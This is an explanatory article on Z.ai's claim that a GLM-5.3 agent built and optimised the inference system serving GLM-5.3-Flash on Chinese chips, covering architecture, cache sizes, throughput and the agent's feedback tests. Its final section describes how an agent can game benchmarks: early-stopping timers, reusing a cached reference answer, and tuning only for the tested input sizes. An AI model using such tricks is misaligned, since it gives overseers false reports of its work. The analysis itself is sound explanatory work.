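# Z.ai's claim that its GLM model built its own inference infrastructure

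## What Z.ai announced, and the background needed to follow it

On 17 September 2026 the Chinese AI company Z.ai announced that a software agent powered by its model GLM-5.3 had done much of the work of building the system that serves a sister model, GLM-5.3-Flash, to the public. The system runs on more than 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips. Z.ai called the work an early form of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system improves AI systems that then carry out the next round of improvements. It added that full RSI was still far off.

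Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder and chief scientist, announced the result in a long thread on X and shared a technical post from the company's blog. According to *刚刚，智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* (2026), a report on both by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, Tang wrote that GLM-5.3-Flash went from its first run on Chinese chips to carrying all of its production traffic (requests from real users) in two weeks. Over the same period, the amount of text the system could process in a given time grew 3.2-fold. Tang was most struck that human engineers had not done all of this alone. An "Infra Agent" running on GLM-5.3 had analysed bottlenecks, proposed optimisations and changed some of the code. People still set the goals, built the feedback that the agent worked from and reviewed the risky changes. Tang concluded that a minimal loop now exists, in which the model optimises the system that serves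 it.

The GLM team said it first tried its models on understanding code and on cybersecurity, where they searched complicated programs for vulnerabilities. As the models improved, the team began using them on the company's own AI systems. It reported seeing a model finish tasks that used to take a group of senior infrastructure engineers several weeks.

Other companies had made similar claims before Z.ai. *智谱唐杰披露首个RSI进展* (2026), a report by the Chinese-language news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), called Z.ai's case the first that a Chinese model maker had disclosed from a production system. It set the case beside two American ones: Anthropic's statement in June that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, and OpenAI's announcement in early September that it had built an "automated research intern". AI普瑞斯's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) noted that Z.ai had raised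 33.5 billion yuan the week before and had earmarked 60% of it for recursive self-improvement. Z.ai therefore had a reason to prefer that label to a plainer one, such as automated performance tuning, though this does not make the engineering less real.

### The company and the two models

Z.ai began in 2019 as Zhipu AI, and much of the Chinese press still uses the Chinese form of that name. According to the company profile accompanying the talk *Z.ai GLM-4.6*, it grew out of the Knowledge Engineering Group at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its founders included the professors Tang and Li Juanzi, and Zhang Peng is the chief executive. The company adopted the Z.ai brand abroad in 2025 and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 as Knowledge Atlas Technology. KrASIA's *Inside Z.ai's turnaround after falling behind in enterprise AI* describes a firm that for years installed private copies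 of its models for governments and businesses, then recovered largely through models that write code. Its market value was at one point HK$1.3 trillion, about US$166 billion.

GLM is Z.ai's line of language models. GLM-5.3 did the work on the new system, and GLM-5.3-Flash is the model that the system runs. Despite its name, GLM-5.3-Flash is not a trimmed copy of GLM-5.3.

GLM-5.3, the flagship, has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, with about 753 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. Z.ai improved on GLM-5.2 through post-training, in which a developer takes a model that has already learned from a vast body of text and trains it further on tasks. According to company results reported in My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, the score rose from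 46.2 to 66.9 on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, and from 4.6 to 28.3 on Terminal-Bench 3.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. An agent repairing a serving system would use these skills.

GLM-5.3-Flash is smaller than GLM-5.3, and Z.ai trained it separately, from a different base model. According to Z.ai's release text, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, it has 320 billion parameters, of which only 18 billion are used to process any one token. It was the first model in the GLM-5 series that Z.ai built from the start to take in images and video as well as text, and it accepts inputs of up to a million tokens. Z.ai also changed the internal design from GLM-5.3's so that long inputs take less compute. The price is correspondingly lower, at about a tenth of GLM-5.3's according to Global Times' *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips*.

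Reports have confused the two models. AI普瑞斯 opened its article by crediting GLM-5.3-Flash with optimising the infrastructure that serves GLM-5.3-Flash. Z.ai invited the confusion in its August text by describing a loop in which "the model helped optimize the system serving the model itself". Strictly, that is wrong, because one model worked on the system that serves another Z.ai model.

### From August to September

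Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, at first only through its own coding products and its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. It held back the weights, the parameters people need to run the model on their own machines, for about two more weeks of safety evaluation because it had found that the model's hacking skills had grown faster than expected.

Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3-Flash under the alias Ox Alpha, on the coding tool OpenCode and on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many different models. Within a week it was among the most heavily used models on both. 澎湃新闻 reported that it processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days, and counting back from the release puts the start at about 20 August. On 26 August Z.ai revealed that the model was its own, published the weights under a permissive licence and said that Chinese chips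 had handled all of the test traffic.

Much of September's news was already in that August release. Z.ai wrote that it had built a dedicated inference engine for the chips, that performance had risen threefold over its first version on the same hardware, and that the cost per token was comparable to that of mainstream Nvidia chips. It also wrote that an infrastructure agent powered by GLM-5.3 had "assisted engineers" in writing and tuning low-level code, diagnosing bottlenecks and improving the serving software. Readhub's short digest of the launch, *智谱发布并开源多模态模型 GLM-5.3-Flash*, briefly repeated the point about the agent. The release described a cluster of "tens of thousands" of chips, while the technical documentation that Z.ai shared with Global Times that week already gave the figure as more than 100,000.

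In September, Z.ai added the label of recursive self-improvement, which the August text does not use, and the two-week timescale. It also explained how the team fed test results to the agent, and described three specific faults that the agent had traced and repaired, one of them in a public code library where outsiders can look at the change. The August text described the agent as assisting engineers, but Tang now credited it with most of the work, according to *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现* (吕, 2026), a 17 September news item for the business outlet Yicai.

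Chinese chips carried all of the Ox Alpha traffic, so the first run on those chips must have come before about 20 August, and the two weeks must have ended by early September. The September post is best read as explaining, in new and more ambitious terms, work that Z.ai had already finished or nearly finished when it released the model.

### How a language model answers a request

Training a model means adjusting its parameters until it predicts text well. Inference means using the finished model to answer requests, without changing its parameters. The system Z.ai described does inference, so changing it can make answers faster and cheaper but does not make the model more capable.

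A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a programmer pastes in a file of 2,000 tokens, asks why it crashes, and gets an answer 100 tokens long. The model produces this answer in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it reads the file and the question in a single pass, processing all the tokens in parallel because they are available from the start. This pass also produces the first token of the answer. In the second phase, called decode, the model produces the other 99 tokens one at a time, with a separate pass for each, because each token depends on the ones before it.

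Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic. Decode requires little arithmetic per pass, but the chip has to fetch a large volume of parameters from memory for every new token, so memory speed usually limits decoding speed. Operators reduce this bottleneck by decoding for many users at once, because parameters fetched once can be used for a whole batch of requests.

This work runs on accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, and Huawei's Ascend chips are a Chinese example. Even at one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3-Flash takes up 320 gigabytes, which is too much for one accelerator, so several have to share the model and pass intermediate results back and forth.

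For each pass through the model, an accelerator runs a long series of kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two tables or rescaling a list of numbers. A kernel written for one chip may run slowly on another or fail to run at all, which is why moving a model to unfamiliar hardware takes so much engineering. Fixing a single kernel can be worth the effort because every pass for every user runs it.

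Decode would be very slow without the KV cache. To compute its next token, a model uses all the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. Attention needs two lists of numbers, a "key" and a "value", for each earlier token in each of the model's layers (its successive stages of calculation). These lists do not change once the model has computed them, so the system stores them in the cache. Otherwise it would have to process the programmer's 2,000 tokens again for every token of the answer.

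The price of the cache is memory. In the plainest design its size is

2 × layers × numbers per list × bytes per number × tokens.

In an imaginary model with 45 layers, lists of 1,024 numbers and two bytes for each number, every token adds about 184 kilobytes to the cache. The programmer's file needs some 370 megabytes, which is manageable, but an input of a million tokens needs 184 gigabytes for one user, more than many accelerators hold. Real models use various techniques to reduce this. Z.ai gives GLM-5.3-Flash, which also has 45 layers, a cache 4.4 times smaller per layer than that of GLM-5.3. Z.ai says memory was still the main constraint on the Chinese chips. Several of its optimisations use more of another resource to save memory.

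A serving system consists of the software that receives requests, groups them into batches, assigns prefill and decode to different machines, and moves the caches between them, together with the hardware it runs on. The usual measure of its performance is throughput, the number of tokens it processes per unit of time. For example, 62 trillion tokens in six days averages about 120 million tokens a second. If throughput triples on the same chips, each token costs roughly a third as much to serve. Larger batches raise throughput but can slow responses for individual users, since each request may have to wait for the others in its batch.

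The last term is "coding agent". A language model on its own only produces text. A coding agent is a language model inside a program that acts on that text. The model writes a command, the program runs it and returns the output, and the model uses the output to choose its next command. The agent can therefore read files, edit them, run tests and try again after a failure, for hours if necessary. Z.ai had been training its models for such work for some time. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the first model of the series, describes training methods meant to let a model learn from long sequences of this kind of interaction. The Infra Agent is a coding agent that Z.ai used on its own serving system. During this work, the code around GLM-5.3-Flash changed, but the parameters of GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash stayed fixed.

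On the afternoon of the announcement, the financial site 东方财富网 ran a story headlined *智谱GLM公开国内大模型首个RSI实践* (2026), which said that AI had built its own inference system on a cluster of 100,000 domestic chips. Judging that claim requires knowing what Z.ai built, how well it performs, and how much of the work GLM-5.3 did and how much the engineers did. It also requires deciding whether "own" is accurate, and whether a model that speeds up the serving of a sibling model has improved itself at all.

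## The serving system and the chips it runs on

Z.ai had to fit a large model of a new design onto chips with little memory and unfinished software. The August release text lists memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can read its memory) as a main constraint alongside capacity, especially for inputs of up to a million tokens. 爱范儿 reported that some kernels had poor support on the Chinese chips and that engineers had to work out much that a mature platform would have documented. The same system also had to handle images and video.

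Z.ai has not named the chips. Alderson, in *What GLM-5.3 Flash running on Chinese hardware actually means*, assumes they are Huawei's Ascend 910C. He says that chip has 96 gigabytes of memory, a bandwidth of about 3 terabytes a second and roughly 60% of the speed of Nvidia's four-year-old H100, but warns that reliable figures are hard to find. Exame's *O misterioso modelo de IA da China que roda em chips chineses* (2026) instead names the MTT S5000 from Moore Threads, with 80 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second.

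### The model

GLM-5.3-Flash is a "mixture of experts" model. In most of its layers, the bulk of the parameters are in 288 separate blocks, called experts, and the model selects eight of them for each token. It uses only 18 billion of its 320 billion parameters for each token. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the next token may need any of the other experts. The published weights take up about 306 GiB (329 GB), according to the *GLM-5.3-Flash* recipe for vLLM, an open-source serving engine.

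Large batches matter a great deal for such a model. If the model assigned tokens to experts at random, a batch of 100 would use about 94% of the experts in each layer. The chips would then have to read nearly the whole model from memory for every decoding pass, and only a large batch would spread that reading over many tokens. Chips with little memory can hold fewer requests' caches, so their batches are smaller and each token costs more.

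Z.ai therefore chose a design with a small cache. According to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, 34 of the 45 layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi models. The other 11 use sparse attention.

A KDA layer does not store a key and a value for every earlier token. Each of its "heads", which are units of attention working in parallel, keeps one square table of numbers, S, and updates it whenever a token arrives:

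S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) Diag(α_t) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

k_t and v_t are the new token's key and value, and I is the identity matrix. The numbers in α_t shrink the old contents of the table, each row at its own rate. The factor with β_t then removes some of what the table holds under the new key, and the last term writes in the new value. The head reads from the table by multiplying it by a third list, the query.

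The table is the same size after a million tokens as after one, but the layer cannot look up an earlier token exactly because it has blended all of them together. The 11 sparse-attention layers make up for this by keeping a separate entry for each token. They store a single compressed list, shared by all the heads, in place of separate keys and values. A small indexer scores the earlier tokens, and the layer reads only the highest-scoring entries. This reduces reading and arithmetic, though the system still has to store every entry because a later token may need it. Z.ai also merges every four of the indexer's keys into one, which reduces the work of searching very long inputs.

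### How much cache a million tokens need

SGLang's guide to *GLM-5.3-Flash* gives the length of the compressed list as 512 numbers, with no extra numbers for the token's position. SGLang is the open-source serving engine on which Z.ai built its own. At two bytes per number, the growing part of the cache is

11 layers × 512 numbers × 2 bytes = 11,264 bytes per token,

or 11.3 gigabytes for a million tokens. The KDA tables add a fixed amount per request. With the 64 heads of dimension 128 that ApX's *GLM-5.3 Flash* page lists, and four bytes per number, they need

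34 layers × 64 heads × 128 × 128 numbers × 4 bytes ≈ 143 megabytes.

A single million-token request therefore needs about 11.4 gigabytes of cache. The plain 45-layer design in the earlier example, with keys and values of 1,024 numbers each, needed 184 gigabytes. Having only 11 layers with a growing cache cuts that roughly fourfold, and storing 512 numbers per token and layer instead of 2,048 cuts it another fourfold. ApX gives a cache of 1,440 kilobytes per token, over a hundred times too much, because it treats all 45 layers as ordinary attention.

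Measurements on other hardware roughly match these calculations. HelixML's *GLM-5.3-Flash on RTX PRO 6000, Part 1* (2026) describes running a compressed version of the model on four Nvidia workstation GPUs, with one byte per number in the growing cache. On each GPU, 20.8 GiB held just over three million tokens, or about 7,400 bytes per token. The sum above gives 5,632 bytes at that precision; the indexer's keys and some padding probably account for the rest. The KDA tables used about 148 megabytes per request across the four GPUs, within 4% of the calculated size.

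Even this small cache fills the chips quickly. On a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips, the weights take up 41 gigabytes of each chip, leaving 39 for the cache and working memory. All the heads share the compressed list, so each chip needs a full copy even when the heads are divided among the chips. The server then has room for three requests of a million tokens each at once, or about 30 requests of 100,000 tokens.

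### What each technique trades

Most of Z.ai's techniques add computation or traffic between chips to use less memory or read it less often. The exception is lower precision, which gives up some accuracy instead. Z.ai stores both the weights and the activations (the intermediate results of each layer) in eight bits, usually written W8A8. In 16 bits, the weights alone would take up about 658 gigabytes, more than the eight-chip server's 640 gigabytes of memory.

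INT8 and FP8 are both eight-bit number formats. INT8 uses evenly spaced whole numbers, while FP8 uses floating-point numbers, which cover a wider range with finer steps near zero. Z.ai published the weights in FP8, which Alderson says the Ascend 910C cannot process natively. A system running on that chip would need to convert the weights to INT8.

Z.ai also stores the cache in a mixture of INT8, FP8 and the 16-bit format BF16, but it has not said which parts use which format. Rounding is riskier in the KDA tables, where each update builds on the last, than in a token's cache entry, which the system writes only once. One of the faults the agent later repaired was an accumulating error of this kind.

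SGLang's developers found that, on Nvidia's GB300, a cache with one-byte values held about 1.8 times as many tokens as one with two-byte values in the same space. Throughput rose by 2.9% to 5.7%, and scores on a test of school mathematics did not measurably change. HelixML cautions that short answers can look fine even when small errors in the cache damage the model's recall of long inputs. Z.ai's release does not compare the accuracy of the eight-bit service with that of the model at full precision.

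Tensor parallelism splits a single layer's work among several chips, which then exchange partial results. Z.ai applies it to the KDA layers and to the output layer, which scores every word piece in the vocabulary. Each KDA head has its own table, so eight chips can hold eight heads each, and a request's tables take 18 megabytes per chip instead of 143. The output layer has about 634 million parameters, and splitting it saves each chip from storing and reading more than a gigabyte at 16-bit precision. The chips must communicate at every pass, and Z.ai keeps the splitting inside one server, where links between chips are normally fastest.

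This does not help the 11 sparse-attention layers, because their compressed lists cannot be divided by head. Z.ai lists another technique, Layer Split, without explaining it. The name suggests that each chip stores the caches of only some layers and sends them to the other chips when needed. If so, the eight-chip server would no longer hold eight copies of the caches, and its limit would rise in principle from three requests of a million tokens each to about 27, but traffic between the chips would increase greatly.

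ReplaySSM deals with a weakness of KDA. (An SSM, or state-space model, is another design that carries a fixed-size state from token to token.) The system often needs to return to an earlier point, but a KDA layer overwrites its tables at every token, so the system can go back only if it has kept a copy. For example, when a coding agent resends its whole history with one new message, the system can skip the old part if it still has the tables from where that part ended. Many systems also speed up decoding by guessing several tokens ahead and checking the guesses together, and they must go back after a wrong guess.

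Each copy takes 143 megabytes. In HelixML's test, turning on this kind of guessing cut the number of KDA states that fitted in memory from 543 to 234. 爱范儿 describes ReplaySSM as using more computation to save memory. Judging by its name, the system keeps an occasional copy plus the inputs of the tokens since then, and reruns the updates to rebuild a later state. For one layer, the inputs take roughly 50 kilobytes per token, compared with 4.2 megabytes for the tables.

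The operator also has to decide how to split memory between the KDA tables and the growing cache. LMSYS (2026), the organisation behind SGLang, describes this problem for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has the same two kinds of memory. SGLang fixes the sizes of the two pools at startup, so if the traffic differs from what the operator expected, one pool runs out while the other still has space. On four Nvidia B300 GPUs, SGLang's developers raised the throughput of GLM-5.3-Flash by 26% by moving memory from the tables to the cache and adjusting when prefill runs.

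Across the cluster, Z.ai separates the work into pools of machines for encoding, prefill and decode. Encoding turns images and video into a form the language model can read. On a shared machine, one user's long video or document can delay the next token for everyone else. With separate pools, Z.ai can also add machines to whichever stage is short of them. SGLang's developers tested separating only the encoder on a server handling several long videos at once, and the longest pause in decoding fell from 5.53 seconds to 1.79.

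Separating prefill from decode means that the prefill machines must send each request's cache to the decode machines. The cache for 100,000 tokens is about 1.3 gigabytes at two bytes per number. If the transfer does not overlap with other work, the chips have to wait for it. The agent repaired this fault too.

### What "from scratch" means

Z.ai's release text describes a dedicated engine built "on top of SGLang", a large existing code base that already manages requests, batches and caches. *智谱GLM：AI在十万卡国产集群上自建推理系统 两周推理吞吐大幅提升*, a short item in the Chinese financial daily Securities Times (证券时报), reported that the agent had built and debugged the inference service "from scratch", which is true only in a narrow sense.

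By July 2026 Z.ai had also adapted its inference software to nine Chinese chips, including ones from Huawei and Cambricon, according to 胡喆's *大模型公司造芯* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. That month it completed its purchase of XCore Sigma, which specializes in compilers and inference engines for mixed hardware, as 世界新聞網's *中國智譜採用國產晶片 建成巨型AI數據中心 自建算力邁大步* reported.

Only the combination of this model, these chips and this scale was new, but that still left plenty to do. HelixML found that vLLM could not run the model even on its Nvidia GPUs in the first days, and it got SGLang working only with an unofficial build that replaced six source files. SGLang's support for separating prefill from decode on this model is a preview that its developers have tested only with dummy weights. Z.ai needed a version that could serve real traffic across a very large cluster.

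### The cluster and its suppliers

Z.ai's August figures for the cluster ranged from "tens of thousands" of chips to more than 100,000 in documentation it shared with Global Times. 吕 (2026) reported in *10万张国产卡撑起智谱新模型线上流量* that Z.ai confirmed 100,000 on 27 August. Z.ai has not explained the difference. The lower figure may be loose wording, or may describe one deployment within a larger fleet. The second reading fits a Bloomberg report, relayed by 世界新聞網 in July, that Z.ai had built or was running several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each.

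Bloomberg's source also said that Z.ai had begun using part of a one-gigawatt data centre equipped entirely with Chinese chips. Z.ai may not own all the capacity behind GLM-5.3-Flash. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, said in August that it was supplying domestic computing power and token services for the model, according to 第一财经's *商汤大装置为智谱GLM-5.3-Flash提供国产算力与Token服务* (2026). Nobody has said whether SenseTime's chips are among the 100,000.

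*智谱新模型“牛来”跑在10万国产卡上，SemiAnalaysis评价“英伟达护城河再受考验* cites a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost that the chips may come from Huawei, Moore Threads and Hygon. Z.ai declined to comment. Exame states the three names as fact and calls the Moore Threads chip the main component, whereas Alderson considers Huawei the only plausible supplier at this scale. The number of makes affects how impressive the engineering is, because each needs its own kernels. Z.ai mentions an engine for "this architecture", in the singular, which suggests that most of the work went into one make.

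Z.ai's team told 爱范儿 that it had little mature experience to draw on for a deployment of this size, but it was not alone in China at that scale. On 20 August, 钛媒体's *免部署一键调用，国家超算互联网上线GLM-5.3 API* reported that the National Supercomputing Internet, a state-backed computing platform, was already using what it called the first domestic AI cluster of 100,000 chips.

### Time and throughput

证券时报 reports that the system went from first run to full production traffic in just under two weeks. That is fast for a service of this size, but the figure excludes Z.ai's earlier work, including setting up the cluster and writing software for Chinese chips.

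In its written accounts, Z.ai reports a threefold gain in throughput, while Tang gave the figure as 3.2. The smaller figure may be rounded, or the two may come from different tests. Both compare the finished system with Z.ai's own first version on the same hardware, so they depend heavily on how good that version was. Z.ai has not published what share of the chips' maximum throughput the first version reached. A 3.2-fold gain would raise that share to 32% if it started at 10%, or to 96% if it started at 30%.

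First versions often perform poorly, even on familiar hardware. On the *GLM-5.3-Flash* page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, one user describes running the model on two older Nvidia GPUs and the server's main processor. His first configuration produced 9.7 tokens a second, and tuning raised this to 18.3. On AMD's MI300X and MI325X GPUs, SGLang's developers improved performance by 5% to 17% by changing one setting, because most of the matrix sizes had no tuned kernel. LMSYS's *Serving GLM5.2 NVFP4 Agentic Workload with SGLang* (2026) describes two weeks of tuning on eight B300 GPUs after the first release of support for GLM-5.2. The tuning raised single-user speed above 500 tokens a second and made one kernel 2.33 times faster on long inputs.

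A threefold gain on immature chips is therefore believable and useful, but not extraordinary. It is weak evidence of how the finished system compares with others.

### Cost and traffic

Z.ai's claim that its cost per token is "comparable" to that of mainstream Nvidia GPUs does make such a comparison, but Z.ai has not said which GPU it means or how it did the sum. *英伟达的卡买不到之后，中国大模型靠什么继续跑？* (2026), an analysis by Huxiu, offers a rough formula:

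cost per token ≈ chip cost ÷ (chip performance × software utilisation × model efficiency).

The efficient design of GLM-5.3-Flash gives Chinese chips no advantage over Nvidia GPUs, because the model runs on both. Better serving software raises utilisation, the share of a chip's capacity that does useful work. A Chinese chip with 60% of an H100's performance and the same utilisation produces tokens at the same cost only if it costs 60% as much to own and run. This may well be possible in China, where export controls make Nvidia's best chips scarce.

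The companion claim about "hardware efficiency" is also ambiguous. 爱范儿 describes it as hardware utilisation, but a slow chip can match a fast one on utilisation while producing far fewer tokens.

Alderson doubts that the economics would compare well with those of Nvidia's newest chips. He estimates that the Ascend 910C produces about a fifth as many tokens per watt, enough to raise electricity from 10–20% of the cost of running a cluster to about half. Z.ai may not be using that chip, and it has published no power figures to check his estimate against. The low price of GLM-5.3-Flash does not show that the model is economical to serve. Z.ai lost 4.7 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 724 million, according to 胡喆, so it is used to selling below cost.

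The 62 trillion tokens that the model processed in six days are good evidence that the system worked under heavy real use. They are weaker evidence of efficiency, partly because the service was free. 龙 quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis as putting the traffic at 100 trillion tokens a day, which is about ten times too high. Z.ai's total works out at about 10 trillion a day, as does the 50 trillion in five days that 龙 also reports.

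That rate averages about 1,200 tokens a second per chip across 100,000 chips. In the SGLang developers' best test on B300 GPUs, each GPU handled about 57,000, nearly 50 times as many, though most were cached input tokens that the system did not have to process again. The comparison is very rough, since a B300 is a much more powerful chip, the test kept the GPUs busy throughout and simulated part of the decoding, and many of Z.ai's chips may have been idle or doing other work. Still, the traffic figure cannot support the claim of parity with Nvidia. To support it, Z.ai would need to publish the throughput of a fully loaded chip on a stated mix of requests, along with its response times and power use.

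Outside tests since September have not filled this gap. SemiAnalysis has published measurements of Huawei's newer Ascend 950PR, but they used a DeepSeek model and were not made on Z.ai's cluster. vLLM's recipe includes a working setup for GLM-5.3-Flash on 32 Ascend 910B chips, with eight-bit weights and separate prefill and decode pools. Outsiders can therefore run the model on Huawei hardware in much the way Z.ai describes, but the recipe gives no speeds for this setup. The nearest thing to an outside observation of Z.ai's own service is Alderson's remark that its API is noticeably slower than those of Western providers running the same weights, which could reflect slower chips or larger batches.

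## How the agent worked: dense feedback and human review

Tang's account of the two weeks is largely about diagnosing problems. He wrote that the Infra Agent seldom failed for lack of coding ability, but often could not tell why a change had made the system worse. Z.ai's engineers therefore built layered tests to show the agent where a problem was. According to 吕, Tang considered these tests the real breakthrough, more than any of the optimisations.

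### The working loop

An engineer first gives the agent a goal and some limits. The goal might be to raise decoding throughput by 10%, and the limits might cover which files the agent may edit, which machines it may use and how much numerical error it may introduce. The agent examines the system, forms a hypothesis about what is limiting performance and edits the code to address it. It then tests the change and, depending on the result, keeps it, revises it or drops the hypothesis before starting again. Engineers review every high-risk change.

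澎湃新闻 describes the tests as layered. Presumably the agent checks a single kernel first, then the component that uses it, and then the whole service, so that most bad changes fail within minutes.

GLM-5.3's parameters do not change during a session, so the agent keeps what it learns from a failed test only in the text it is working from, and loses it when the session ends unless it saves it to a file. A test result is therefore most useful when it is short and specific enough to guide the next step.

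Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 for this kind of work. According to Baseten, a company that sells access to the model, some of the training tasks gave it a compute cluster, storage and documentation, and required it to find the bottlenecks in a training system and speed the system up through repeated experiments while keeping the results correct. The Infra Agent did much the same work on a serving system, so its competence is less surprising than if the model had practised only on short programming puzzles.

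### Why the agent got stuck

Tang's example is a test result showing that throughput has fallen by 20%. In a system like Z.ai's, several different faults could cause that drop. The agent's new kernel might be slow at the batch sizes in the test. It might be fast but need so much working memory that fewer requests fit on the chip. Cache transfers might have stopped overlapping with other work, or one of the memory pools might have filled up. Checking each possibility requires a different measurement.

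Each end-to-end benchmark, which tests the whole service at once, takes hours. According to AI普瑞斯, the resulting figure does not show which layer of the system is at fault, which assumption is wrong or what to measure next. An agent with nothing else to go on has to guess at the problem and wait for another benchmark to test each guess.

Senior engineers get past this point through experience. 爱范儿 explains that they know when to look at a timeline of the system's operations, when to run a microbenchmark (a short test of a single operation), and which module's output to compare with a trusted one. Z.ai turned this know-how into tests that the agent can run as needed, and named the results "dense feedback".

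### What dense feedback consists of

Dense feedback covers three questions: whether the calculation is right, where the time goes, and which option wins under which conditions.

To check correctness, an agent can run the changed code and a trusted version on the same input and compare the outputs. These rarely match exactly, because chips round numbers, so programmers commonly accept an output y if

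|y − y_ref| ≤ a + r × |y_ref|

where y_ref is the trusted output, a is an absolute tolerance and r a relative one. If a is zero and r is 0.01, a trusted value of 2.00 allows anything from 1.98 to 2.02.

Feedback on system behaviour shows where the system spends its time. A timeline records which operation ran on which chip or thread, and when. Suppose a transfer and a calculation take 10 milliseconds each. Together they take 20 milliseconds if one waits for the other, but about 10 if they overlap. A timeline would reveal the 10 milliseconds lost to waiting, which timing each operation separately would not.

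The agent uses performance feedback to compare its options, such as two versions of a kernel. One may be faster for a batch of eight requests and the other for a batch of 256, so the agent needs timings over a range of batch sizes and input lengths, and may keep both.

Z.ai also set three requirements for every signal. It must be local, meaning that it concerns a particular parameter, edit, kernel, input condition, thread or code path. It must take little enough time and compute that the agent can test a hypothesis as soon as it forms one. And it must be objectively checkable, which would rule out asking another language model whether a piece of code looks efficient.

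Giving the agent more logs would not meet these requirements. If each of the model's 45 layers launches 20 kernels, a single decoding pass produces 900 timing entries per chip, and eight chips making 20 passes a second produce 144,000 entries every second. At ten tokens per entry, one second of logs would overflow a million-token context. The logs may well contain the explanation for a slowdown, but the agent would have to know what to look for, and it lacked that skill. Z.ai's team told 爱范儿 that a mass of logs and metrics can make it harder for the agent to decide what to do next. A dense signal would be something like "on inputs of this length, this kernel takes 40% longer since your last edit".

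### A worked example

Suppose that one of 16 components has become slow, that each is equally likely to be the culprit, and that the only test is a three-hour benchmark of the whole system. The agent restores the old version of one component at a time and runs the benchmark again. It may find the fault on the first run, or it may need 15, after which only one suspect remains. On average it needs

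(1 + 2 + … + 15 + 15) ÷ 16 ≈ 8.4 runs,

which take about 25 hours. The worst case is 45 hours. If the agent has a five-minute test for each component, the same search takes 42 minutes on average and 75 minutes at worst.

This comparison somewhat overstates the slow benchmark's disadvantage. An agent could restore eight components at once, see whether the speed recovers, and keep halving the list of possible causes. It would then need only four runs, or 12 hours.

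But halving works only if an earlier version was faster, and GLM-5.3-Flash had never run on these chips before. The agent must often have been looking for components that had never been fast. It then has to write an improvement for each candidate, and if the benchmark result does not change, it cannot tell whether it chose the wrong component or wrote a poor improvement. Small gains are also hard to detect in a large test. Doubling the speed of a kernel that takes 2% of the total time saves 1%, which is easily lost in the normal variation between runs. A microbenchmark of that kernel would show the improvement clearly.

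A single score may be enough when tests are quick. In April 2026 Z.ai demonstrated an earlier model, GLM-5.1, tuning a vector database, which searches large collections of data for similar entries. The model's goal was to make the database answer as many queries per second as possible without losing accuracy. According to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy*, the model went through more than 600 iterations in this demonstration, which Z.ai ran internally. At three hours per test, 600 iterations would take 75 days, longer than the two weeks Z.ai reports for the serving system.

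### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Tang called the bare 20% figure a "sparse reward". The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. A reward is sparse if it comes rarely, for example only at the end of a long task. The model then has little evidence about which of its many steps helped.

One standard remedy is reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards along the way. Badly chosen ones can teach the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving towards a goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed a year later, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, how to avoid this. They gave every situation s a score Φ(s) for how promising it is, and set the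 extra reward for moving from s to s′ at

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. When γ is 1, a cyclist who rides in a circle gains nothing, because the points for approaching the goal cancel against those lost on the way back. For any γ, they proved, extra rewards of this form leave the best strategy unchanged.

Dense feedback resembles shaping in that it arrives at intermediate steps, but the Infra Agent received it as information to reason from, not as a training signal. A shaped reward is only a number, whereas a test result can also include a reason, such as a kernel doing the same calculation four times. The agent can act on that reason at once, while a learner that receives only numbers may need many attempts to discover it. An agent could still make the cyclist's mistake by pursuing good results on the local tests and losing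 sight of the whole system. Z.ai also hopes to train later models on these tasks, and the test results would then become actual rewards.

### What the tests can miss

Dense feedback can only detect problems that somebody thought to measure. In the example above, suppose engineers had written tests for only 12 of the 16 components. A quarter of the time, the fault would be in one of the four untested components, and all 12 tests would pass after an hour. The agent would then have only the three-hour benchmark to help it find the fault, or it could wrongly conclude that nothing was broken.

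Even a complete set of component tests would miss some problems. Two components can each be fast alone but delay each other when run together, and a rounding error that grows with input length can pass every test on short inputs. Z.ai's system had both problems, and fixing them made up two of the three repairs the company described. To expose them, somebody had to provide timelines covering several components and comparisons on long inputs. Throughput tests also leave out much that users care about, including how long each person waits and how good the answers are.

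Small errors can also compound. If each of a model's 45 layers inflated its results by 1%, which a tolerance of 0.01 would allow, the combined error could reach 56%. This is an extreme case because errors usually cancel in part, but it shows why an agent still needs occasional tests of the complete system.

### Gaming the tests

An agent can also improve a kernel's score on a performance test without making the kernel faster in general. The main processor usually starts a kernel on the accelerator and continues without waiting for it to finish, so a timer that doesn't account for this may stop too early. A correctness test usually computes the right answer first, and that answer may still be in memory, where the new kernel can reuse it. A kernel can also be fast and correct only for the input sizes in the test.

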